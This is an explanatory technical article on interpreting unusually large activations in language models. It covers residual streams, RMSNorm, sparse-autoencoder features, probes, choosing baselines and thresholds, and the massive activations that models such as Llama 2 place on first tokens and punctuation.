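# Interpreting unusually large activations on individual tokens in language models

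## What an activation is and where in the model it is read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text. To make a prediction, it converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, then revises that list dozens of times. Each of those numbers is an activation. Most activations are small, but a few are far larger than the rest, and people who look inside models to compress them, debug them or check how they handle an instruction regularly have to decide what such a value means. A large activation on the word "must" could mean that the model has detected a command, or it could come from the design of the network, the frequency of the word, the word itself or the text before it. To tell these explanations apart, one first has to know which number one is looking at, because a model computes several kinds and people call all of them "the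 activation of the token".

### One sentence on its way through a model

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the units in which a language model reads it. A typical tokeniser cuts the sentence "You must reply in French." into six tokens: "You", "must", "reply", "in", "French" and the full stop. It often splits rarer words into several tokens. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive teaching tool, uses the phrase "Data visualization empowers", in which "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". Each token has its own set of numbers, so anyone who reports the activation of "empowers" needs to say which token they took it from.

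The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every entry in its vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this point the vector for "must" is the same in every sentence.

From here on the vector is the token's residual stream, or hidden state: a running total to which every part of the network adds. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the design for the Llama family, which later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow. Each layer has an attention block and then a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains many heads working side by side, and at "French" a head compares a query vector computed from "French" with a key vector computed from each token so far. The better the match,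 the more of that token's value vector the head copies into the stream at "French". The feed-forward block works on each token alone. Both follow the same update rule:

h(next) = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, F is the block's computation, and norm is a rescaling step. Because every block only adds, the hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where information stays until a later layer deletes it. A large value at layer 20 may therefore have been added at layer 2. To find the block responsible, an investigator subtracts the state before each block from the state after it.

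Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, so each token has 65 hidden states, counting the embedding. The residual stream for "must" alone therefore contains 65 × 4,096 = 266,240 numbers. A report that "the activation on 'must' was 12" is ambiguous unless it also gives the layer, the point within the layer and the dimension.

After the last block, the model rescales the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every entry in the vocabulary. At the full stop, these scores rank the possible next tokens. According to Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the stream holds little beyond the token's identity at the start, and the model's prediction can be read directly from it at the last layer. So a large value in the earliest states reflects the word, while the same value in a middle layer could reflect the word, its context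 or the prediction being formed.

### Why each block receives a rescaled copy

A running total can grow, and it grows by different amounts for different tokens. If blocks worked on the raw total, their outputs would swell and shrink with it. Most current models prevent this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of an older method. For a hidden state with d dimensions:

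RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(h) = g × h / RMS(h)

The factor g is a list of learned scales, one for each dimension. In a toy example, every scale is 1 and the hidden state is (1, −1, 1, 1). Its RMS is 1, so the block receives it unchanged. If the last number rises to 100, the RMS becomes about 50 and the block receives roughly (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 2), with the first three values now close to zero. Multiplying the whole state by ten doesn't change what the block receives, because the RMS also grows tenfold.

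The block's input therefore keeps the proportions of the hidden state but not its length. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, for any input, the output of RMSNorm lies on a surface that depends only on the learned scales. Before multiplying by those scales, RMSNorm limits each value to a magnitude of at most √d. In a model 4,096 wide, that limit is 64, even for a value that was 5,000 in the residual stream.

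The length of a token's hidden state still matters because each block adds its output to the original state, not to the rescaled copy. A very long state is therefore hard for later blocks to change. For example, if a block adds an update of length 5 at right angles to the current state, a state of length 10 turns by about 27 degrees, while a state of length 1,000 turns by about 0.3 degrees.

It also follows that residual-stream values have no natural unit. If the embedding table and everything the blocks write were multiplied by ten, the activations would be ten times as large, but every RMSNorm, including the final one, would cancel the factor and the model would produce exactly the same text. So a value of 40 in one model may mean the same thing as a value of 400 in another.

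### Five numbers that share a name

The simplest reading of "the activation of 'must'" is the value of one coordinate of that token's residual stream. In theory, a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would mix all the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. But Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) reports that individual coordinates do stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each dimension. A coordinate that stands out may therefore be a by-product of training and correspond to no concept.

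The norm of the hidden state is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It measures the state's overall size, but not whether that size comes from one dimension or many.

A neuron is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward block, which expands the hidden state to three or four times its width before shrinking it again. There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than individual coordinates of the hidden state, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change the result. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal neuron that is large on the word "blue", near zero elsewhere, and can push the output towards blue-related concepts when someone changes it. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In recent models,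 the block also multiplies two intermediate values together, and software may record either one factor or the product as the activation. These can differ in sign as well as size.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is how much of it goes into the sum. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the feature activations. The SAE could therefore lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Developers usually prevent this, as Barez and colleagues explain, by fixing each direction at length 1. The size of a feature activation is thus partly a convention, and the penalty also tends to make activations too small. The reconstruction also loses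 some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an SAE with 16 million features. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict a labelled property, such as whether a token belongs to an instruction. Its score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant. For a standard logistic probe, a score of 3 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 95%, an estimate that assumes the text resembles the training data. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable from the hidden state, but the model may never use it, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising. To check for memorising, researchers usually train the same probe on random labels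 and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe with 92% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a difference of only 7 percentage points, so much of its accuracy could come from memorising.

| Quantity | Unit | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinate | The model's own arbitrary scale | Same dimension, layer and model, other tokens |
| Norm of the hidden state | The same scale, pooled over all dimensions | Same layer and model, other tokens |
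| Feed-forward neuron | The block's internal scale | Same neuron, other tokens |
| SAE feature | Amount of a learned direction, by the SAE's convention | Same feature of the same SAE |
| Probe score | Log-odds, for a logistic probe | Same probe, similar text |

A value of 40 would be unremarkable as a norm in many models, but as a probe score it would indicate implausibly high confidence. Values in different rows can't be converted to a common scale, so a feature activation of 40 and a neuron activation of 3 are not evidence that the feature matters more.

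### Attention weights are shares

Attention weights often appear in the same charts as activations, but they measure how much a head draws on each token. When a head updates "French", the weights it gives to the tokens it can draw on add up to exactly 1. Each weight therefore belongs to a pair of tokens in one head, and it can rise only if another falls. The average weight also depends on the length of the text, so a weight of 0.2 is average when the head can draw on five tokens but 200 times the average when it can draw on a thousand.

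An attention weight alone doesn't measure how much a token contributes to the attention output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the contribution is the weight times a vector computed from the token, so the vector's length can offset the weight. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 12 adds one four times as long. The paper tested BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separator markers, commas and full stops received very large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found the opposite mismatch in GPT-2, where some tokens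 had little weight and very long vectors.

### What a value on an early word cannot reflect

GPT-2, Llama and most other models that generate text process it from left to right. Inside each attention head, a mask sets the weight on every later token to zero, and the feed-forward blocks process each token separately. The hidden state of "must" therefore depends only on "You", "must" and any text before the sentence.

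Changing "French" to "German" in "You must reply in French." leaves every activation on "must" the same, apart from rounding noise. So does adding "not" after "must". Even a large value on "must" therefore cannot depend on the language requested or on the "not". If the model combines the whole instruction, it does so at "French", at the full stop or later, possibly while writing the reply.

In a model with a causal mask, later text cannot affect the activation on an earlier token, so the measuring code can be tested with two versions of a prompt that differ only after the word of interest. If the values on that word differ by more than rounding noise, the code is probably reading the wrong position. The earlier text must be the same in both versions, including any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the user never sees. The tokeniser works on the finished string, so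 adding letters directly after "must" to make "musty" can change the token itself. The test doesn't apply to BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask, because a value on an early word there can reflect the whole sentence.

### Four claims that people rest on a large value

Someone who points to a large activation on the token "must" may be claiming that the value is unusual, that the token matters to the output, that the model represents a concept there, or that the model understood the instruction. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

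Whether a value is unusual depends only on how it compares numerically with many other values of the same quantity from the same place in the same model. The massive activations that many models produce on opening tokens and punctuation are clearly unusual by this measure, and they barely vary with the text.

To show that the token matters to the output, researchers have to change the activation, for example by ablating it, and see whether the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues describe a typical case where researchers take activations from "the capital of Italy is", insert them while the model processes "the capital of France is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A large activation will fail such a test if no later block uses it, and a modest one may pass.

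Barez and colleagues set two requirements for claiming that an activation represents a concept. The activation should predict where the concept is present, and changing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Steering tests the second requirement. Most people start by looking for a theme in the texts where the activation is highest, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but a poor way to confirm it. Sharkey and colleagues report that this method yields plausible themes even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and that annotators gave the same directions in BERT very different meanings when they looked at different collections of texts.

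Understanding an instruction takes more than representing the concepts in it. An activation that stands for the French language could be equally high on "French" in "You must reply in French", "You must not reply in French" and "She teaches French", but only the first asks for a reply in French. A testable definition of comprehension is that behaviour follows the instruction's meaning: the model answers in French when the request is reworded, stops when it is negated, and uses French only in the first paragraph when the request covers only that. Comprehension has to be judged from the replies, because a model can pass these tests without an unusual activation on "must" and can answer in English despite an enormous one.

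## Deciding whether a value is unusually large

Whether 12 is an unusually large activation for the token "must" depends on the baseline. An investigator can compare it with other dimensions of the same token, with other tokens at the same layer, with the same dimension or feature across a large collection of texts, or with the same position in other texts. An activation can be extreme against one baseline and ordinary against another, so anyone who reports an activation as unusual should state the baseline they used.

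### Choosing the baseline

Comparing a value with the token's other dimensions shows whether it dominates the hidden state. A few large values are expected, since about 11 of 4,096 normally distributed values would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. This comparison is also the closest to what the next block receives, because RMSNorm divides each value by the root mean square of the token's hidden state. With 4,096 dimensions and all learned scales at 1, RMSNorm turns a value of 12 into about 19 if the hidden state has norm 40, but into about 0.26 if the norm is 3,000.

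Comparing a dimension's values across tokens at the same layer shows whether it is large everywhere. If the dimension lies between 10 and 14 on nearly every token of the prompt, a value of 12 on "must" is not specific to that token. But a single prompt has few tokens, and they share a topic. A corpus provides millions of tokens for comparison, but it needs to resemble the prompt. Almost any token in a chat instruction could look unusual compared with tokens from encyclopedia articles.

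Position matters most at the start of a text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a value of 2,622 in Llama 2 7B, about 13,000 times the median size at that layer. Across 100 texts, they found that the largest value averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, so 2,622 is less than half a standard deviation above the model's average at that position.

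Conversely, a value of 0.9 doesn't stand out among a token's other dimensions at that layer, where about one value in ten exceeds 0.6. But if its dimension stays between −0.1 and 0.1 everywhere else in the corpus, 0.9 is very unusual for that dimension.

Standard deviations can mislead when a dimension has a few enormous values. Suppose a dimension is about 0.2 on 4,094 tokens and 2,500 on the other two. Its standard deviation is about 55, so a value of 50 on an ordinary token would be less than one standard deviation above the mean, even though it is 250 times the usual value. Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups of tokens in standard deviations, has the same weakness. Medians and percentiles don't have this problem.

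### How depth changes the scale

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the norm of a typical token's hidden state grows by about 4.5% a layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045³⁶) overall. A dimension whose value stayed proportional to the norm would grow from 2 at layer 5 to almost 10 at layer 41, passing a fixed threshold of 6 at about layer 30. On a chart of raw values, the dimension would seem to be growing in importance, although only the scale of the hidden state had changed.

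Dividing each value by the median norm of the tokens at its layer removes the trend. If the median norm is 100 at layer 5, it will be about 488 at layer 41, but the dimension's value will be 0.02 times the median norm at both layers. Anthropic describes a similar correction in its Transformer Circuits Thread. Before training SAEs, it multiplies all the activations by one number, chosen so that the average squared norm equals the number of dimensions.

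The 4.5% rate is specific to GPT2-XL. Norms grow faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, and in some other open models they shrink over part of the network, so investigators need to measure the trend in their own model.

They should also leave the opening token out of that measurement, because its values change differently across blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the largest values in Llama 2 7B and found that they appear abruptly at block 4 of 64 and stay nearly constant until block 62, which adds values of similar size and opposite sign. Comparing an opening token before and after block 4 would show an enormous jump regardless of the text.

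### Two published thresholds

Sun, Chen and colleagues call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. They take the median over every dimension of every token in the text at one layer, or about 40,000 values for a short sentence. The table gives their figures for Llama 2 7B, with the multiples calculated from the rounded median.

| Rank by size | Magnitude | Approximate multiple of the median |
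|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,622 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 1,547 | 7,700 |
| 3 | 802 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 477.3 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 156.9 | 780 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 230 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 53 |
| Median | 0.2 | 1 |

Four values clearly pass. The fifth is above 100 but probably less than 1,000 times the median, though this is uncertain because the median is rounded to one digit. A value of 12 would be among the hundred largest here but far too small to count as massive.

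An older rule applies to whole dimensions. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to compress models by storing most numbers in 8 bits, but a few very large values ruined the precision of the rest. They defined an "outlier feature" as a dimension of the hidden state that reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. "Feature" here does not mean a direction learned by an SAE.

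Dettmers and colleagues chose the 6.0 threshold because keeping every dimension with values that large or larger at higher precision stopped the loss of quality. They then set the layer and token requirements so that the rule would find a single outlier dimension in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. They counted values at the inputs to the attention and feed-forward matrices. In current models, most of these inputs are rescaled copies of the residual stream, so a threshold of 6.0 on them isn't equivalent to 6.0 in the residual stream itself.

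The two rules select very different sets of values. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. There are often fewer than ten massive activations among tens of millions of values. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a slightly stricter version of the older rule to Llama 2 and found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, but no massive activations in any of those dimensions.

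Much of this separation follows from the definitions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a dimension must reach 6.0 on about 246 tokens to count as an outlier dimension. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear on only about two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the massive-activation rule to 18 models, with and without the special marker many tokenisers place at the start of a text. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models had them only when the marker was present, so a baseline collected without the marker would be wrong for a prompt that includes it. Some values in the Gemma 3 models exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number the common 16-bit format can hold. Such values can turn into infinity in that format, so the team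 had to run those models in 32-bit precision.

Experiments by Owen and colleagues also show how much the rule depends on the median. In one version of a small Llama model, the largest value was 235 and the median was 0.2, a ratio of 1,175, which satisfies the rule. In another version, the largest value was 1,512 but the median was 3.1, a ratio of only 488. That fails a strict reading of the rule, but they still list the model as having massive activations.

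Papers also use different names for the same kinds of large value. According to *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026), one paper calls those that occur on many tokens "outliers" and the rare ones "activation spikes", while another calls them "normal outliers" and "massive outliers". *Mind the Spike* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, notes that the relationship between massive activations and attention sinks also depends on the rule researchers use to identify massive activations.

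### Kurtosis and privileged dimensions

Kurtosis is a way to detect extreme coordinates without choosing a cut-off. For a hidden state whose coordinates have mean m:

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (hᵢ − m)²]²

Kurtosis gives extreme values a very large weight because it uses fourth powers. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 4,095 coordinates followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last one were 100, the kurtosis would be about 2,060.

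Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* used kurtosis to show that some coordinates stand out. Researchers call these coordinates privileged. If none stood out, each concept would spread over many coordinates, and the values would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The researchers found a kurtosis far above 3 in a 200-million-parameter model, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same hidden states.

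They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values now appeared in the coordinates the blocks used, and the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3. Further tests ruled out the normalisation step and made rounding error an unlikely cause, so the researchers suspect Adam.

So someone investigating "must" will probably find a few dimensions that are large whatever the token is. In the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A high kurtosis is a sign of such dimensions but doesn't identify them or show which tokens they are large on, so the investigator still has to look at each dimension's distribution.

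### Percentiles and firing rates for SAE features

Most SAE features are zero on most tokens, so a useful baseline needs both how often the feature fires and where the value falls among its non-zero activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines firing frequency as the share of inputs on which the activation reaches a small fixed threshold.

A value at the 90th percentile of a feature's non-zero activations is rarer if the feature seldom fires. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one in Gemma-2-2B, learned by a relative of an SAE, that is labeled "intensified" and fires on 0.19% of tokens. The top tenth of its non-zero activations covers about one token in 5,300. For a feature that fires on 95% of tokens, the top tenth covers about one token in 11. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that typically only 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's features fire more than 90% of the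 time, but in one SAE the figure was 10.18%.

A low firing rate doesn't make a feature meaningful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often features fired and how well people could interpret them. One of the clearest features, for a raised diaphragm, did fire rarely, on only 159 of 500,000 samples.

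Feature browsers can make high values look more typical than they are. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's browser takes its examples from evenly spaced ranges of activation, and suggests also showing the share of activations in each range. Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 10, the browser has five ranges of width 2, and 98% of the non-zero activations are below 2. Four of the five groups of examples would represent only 2% of the non-zero activations.

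Percentiles also work for scores that measure how closely a token matches a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens labelled with a concept against unrelated tokens. The unrelated tokens came only from samples without the concept, because attention can spread information about it to neighbouring tokens. In one set of labelled images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the unrelated ones. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The highest scores were much more reliable, and detection got worse when it used more than the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens.

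### Why longer texts have larger maxima

People often summarise a text by its largest activation, but that number tends to rise with length even when nothing else differs. Suppose every token independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding some level. The chance that at least one token does so is:

50 tokens: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

5,000 tokens: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If the values in a 50-token prompt and a 950-token prompt are drawn independently from the same distribution, the largest of the 1,000 values will be in the longer prompt 95% of the time, largely regardless of the distribution's shape.

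Google DeepMind ran into this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested the probes on short harmless prompts and on very long ones, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The long prompts combined harmless coding requests with whole code repositories. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each probe wrongly flagged.

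| How the probe combines token scores | Short prompts | Very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% |

Adding code changes the content of a text as well as its length, so the content could have caused some of the false alarms. But the error rate of the probe that took a mean went down when the same code was added. A mean can still miss a strong signal on a few tokens, because a long text dilutes it. Neither a mean nor a maximum is always better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes that a maximum biases a probe towards the single most extreme token, yet found that such probes did fairly well on one dataset, possibly because specific words were enough to determine the answer there.

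A fair test compares the maximum over a 50-token prompt with the maxima of many other 50-token passages. Similarly, someone who checks 16,384 features on "must" should expect up to about 16 to exceed their own 99.9th percentile by chance, so the most striking feature needs to be confirmed on new texts.

### Charts that hide or create outliers

A heat map colours each token by its activation, so how large a value looks depends heavily on the scale. Suppose the opening token has a value of 2,600, "must" has 12 and the remaining tokens have 3. On a linear scale from 0 to 2,600, "must" gets 0.5% of the full colour and the remaining tokens get 0.1%, so they look identical. If the investigator removes the opening token and rescales, "must" gets the strongest colour on the chart, even though its value is still 12.

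Software defaults make this easy to miss. Cardiff NLP's *visualize* tool colours scores from red at −1 to turquoise at 1 unless the user changes the limits. A score of 0.5 is halfway between white and turquoise on that scale, but fully turquoise if the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. An attention viewer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and a relative one that gives more contrast on long texts. Its help text includes a warning that the relative option gives each panel its own colour scale.

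Scaling a heat map's colours to each prompt's own maximum can hide large differences between prompts. For example, a prompt where "must" is 12 and every other token is 4 looks the same as one where the values are 1.2 and 0.4. Every prompt also gets a token at full colour, even when all its values are ordinary. Colouring each token by its value's percentile among corpus values for the same dimension and layer avoids both problems.

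A single very large norm can pull the mean far from the norms of the ordinary tokens. If the first token in a 128-token text has a norm of 3,000 and each of the others has 30, the mean is 53, which matches none of the tokens. In a 10-token text with the same pattern, the mean is 327, so short prompts appear to have much larger activations than long ones. The median is 30 in both texts.

Unusually large activations distort measures of spread even more. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated how much of the variance in a model's hidden states lies along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 97%, and it dropped to 3% when they left out the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7% after the same step, so dropping the first token isn't always enough. Sparse autoencoders for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance,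 but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Filtering by norm can catch extreme tokens wherever they occur. On a set of SAEs released for Qwen models, Delisle and Tan tried removing tokens with norms above 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cut-off removed about 0.8% of tokens at the early and middle layers they tested. Hardly any tokens had norms between 5 and 20 times the median, so the choice of cut-off made little difference.

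## Ruling out the large values that models put on first tokens and punctuation

Llama 2 7B produces enormous values on almost any token that comes first in a text, and on the first full stop or line break. If a prompt begins with "Reply in French.", for example, the token "Reply" might have a value of 800 in one dimension. That is more than a thousand times larger than most values in the sentence, but it has nothing to do with the instruction. Many other models do something similar, so an investigator who finds an enormous value should check for this pattern before considering the word's frequency, identity or context.

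### How a spike appears, persists and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the largest values through seven Llama and Qwen models. In the first few blocks, the tokens that would later carry massive activations (spike tokens) had values of ordinary size. Then one or two early feed-forward blocks added extreme values to a few of their dimensions. The blocks after that typically added values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions. Because the residual stream is a running total, the extreme values stayed there until one or more late blocks added values of similar size and opposite sign.

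| Model | Blocks | Spike appears at block | Spike cancelled at block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Each layer has two blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2. Because of the causal mask, a spike on the first token cannot depend on the rest of the prompt.

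### How one feed-forward block produces the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the jump in Llama 2 7B with a short derivation. Let h be the token's hidden state after RMSNorm. Each neuron in the feed-forward block has two weight vectors, g and u, and multiplies two projections of h, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

neuron = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

For large positive inputs, SiLU returns almost exactly what it receives, so the neuron is roughly (g·h)(u·h). In the neurons that contribute most to the spike, g and u point in almost the same direction, which makes the product close to a square. Each output dimension is a weighted sum of neurons, and in the spike dimensions a single direction dominates that sum:

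output ≈ λ(s·h)²

Here s is the dominant direction, with length 1, and λ is the gain. RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, if the learned scales are counted as part of the block's weights. The projection s·h is therefore √d × cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and h, and squaring it gives:

output ≈ λ × d × cos²θ

The paper's printed last line is λ√d cos θ, which leaves out the square.

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token with cos θ = 0.5 gets an output of 1,024λ and a token with cos θ = 0.02 gets about 1.6λ, or 2,560 and about 4 with a gain of 2.5. The first output is 625 times the second, whereas the printed formula would make it only 25 times as large. A cosine of 0.02 is ordinary, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, ignoring the sign. The block therefore adds very little to these dimensions for most tokens and a very large amount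 for the few whose hidden states point towards s, the trigger direction.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, used another method to find a single trigger direction. They approximated the same block of Llama 2 7B with a matrix, computed a full set of perpendicular input directions from that matrix, and ran each direction through the real block. Only one produced a very large output. For first tokens, the block raised the average norm from 3.49 to 932.

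Very few weights produce these large values. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed five rows in each of two weight matrices in one early block of Llama 3 8B, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they instead zeroed all the other rows of those two matrices, accuracy was still 71.0%.

The derivation fits some models much better than others. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked whether SiLU's output resembles its input on first tokens. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they judged the approximation acceptable in just one of six models. They propose a simpler trigger, a single dimension of the block's input, which is dimension 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one example from that model, the first token had a value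 of 8.8 in dimension 894 and less than 2 in every other dimension. The later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894.

To test this, they gave the block random inputs and moved the largest value into a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared when they used dimension 894, but not when they used dimension 0 or 1742. In this account too, once the trigger value is large, the output grows with its square, so doubling the trigger roughly quadruples the spike.

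### Why almost any first token sets it off

An ordinary token's attention output is a mixture of what its heads copy from earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so in every head it attends only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1. For that token, the attention block amounts to multiplying its normalised state by a matrix that is the same in every prompt. In trained models, this multiplication turns the first token towards the trigger direction.

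Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in each model's vocabulary in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced a spike, and the lowest share in any of the seven models was 98.4%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. The same tokens rarely spiked in later positions. Wang and colleagues likewise found that tokens had a projection of about 1.5 on the trigger direction in the first position and a much smaller one in the second.

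The same reasoning predicts an exception when a text has no start marker and only repeats one word, as in "must must must". Every copy attends to identical value vectors, so its attention output is the same as if it attended only to itself. In models such as Llama, where position affects only the attention weights, every copy therefore has the same hidden state as the first, including the spike.

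### Full stops, line breaks and a few small words

Models differ in which tokens, besides the first, have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only on the first token in Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2. Llama 2 7B also has them on the first full stop or line break. A third group, which includes Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, has them on more kinds of punctuation and on words such as "and", "from" and "of". Numerals such as "2" can also have them, but only in some contexts, such as dates and years. In Mixtral, the affected words are mostly near the start of a long text.

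If a prompt to Mixtral begins "Translate the first of these letters", a value in the thousands on "of" is not evidence that the model has identified which letter to translate. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models put spikes on such tokens because the tokens carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it.

Researchers disagree about how punctuation reaches the trigger direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute it to attention. In their account, the embeddings of full stops and line breaks align with the learned scales of RMSNorm, which makes them unusually large after rescaling. Early heads then put most of their weight on the token itself, which leaves it in nearly the same situation as a first token. The same fixed matrix then turns it towards the trigger.

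An experiment by Wang and colleagues conflicts with this account. They removed every attention block from Llama 2 7B and ran each vocabulary item through the model by itself. The full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the start-of-text marker had four of the five largest norms after layer 2, so these tokens can evidently spike without attention.

But attention must be involved, because only the first full stop in a text spikes in this model. All full stops start from the same embedding, and feed-forward blocks process each token alone, so only attention can make the second one different from the first. Perhaps the feed-forward blocks can produce the spike on their own, and attention to earlier tokens can prevent it.

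Results from Oh and colleagues on Mistral-7B fit this explanation. Without a start marker, the first full stop spiked but the first token didn't. When they put the marker at the start, it spiked instead of the full stop. When they put the marker after the full stop, where the causal mask kept it from affecting the full stop, both spiked.

### What normalisation leaves of the token

The two largest values in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and −1,507. If both are on one token, the root mean square of its 4,096 values is:

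√((2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

With learned scales of 1, RMSNorm divides every entry by 46.4. The next block receives about 55 and −32 in the two spike dimensions, and an entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. On an ordinary token with a root mean square of 0.4, the same entry would become 0.5, more than 100 times as large.

Spike tokens differ from one another mostly in those small entries. If the other 4,094 values have a root mean square of 0.4, their combined length is about 26, compared with 2,968 for the two spike values. Two spike tokens with unrelated content would still have a cosine similarity above 0.999. While the spike is present, each block therefore receives almost the same vector for every spike token. The small values remain in the residual stream, and later blocks can read them again once the spike has been cancelled.

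Measurements agree with this calculation. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through Llama 2 7B, collected every hidden state with a norm above 500, and found an average angle of only 3.1 degrees between them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, which adds no start marker, so the first token is an ordinary word from the prompt. Once the spike had formed, the hidden states of first tokens from different tasks were nearly identical. Comparing prompts by their first tokens' hidden states at a middle layer will therefore make even unrelated prompts look almost the same.

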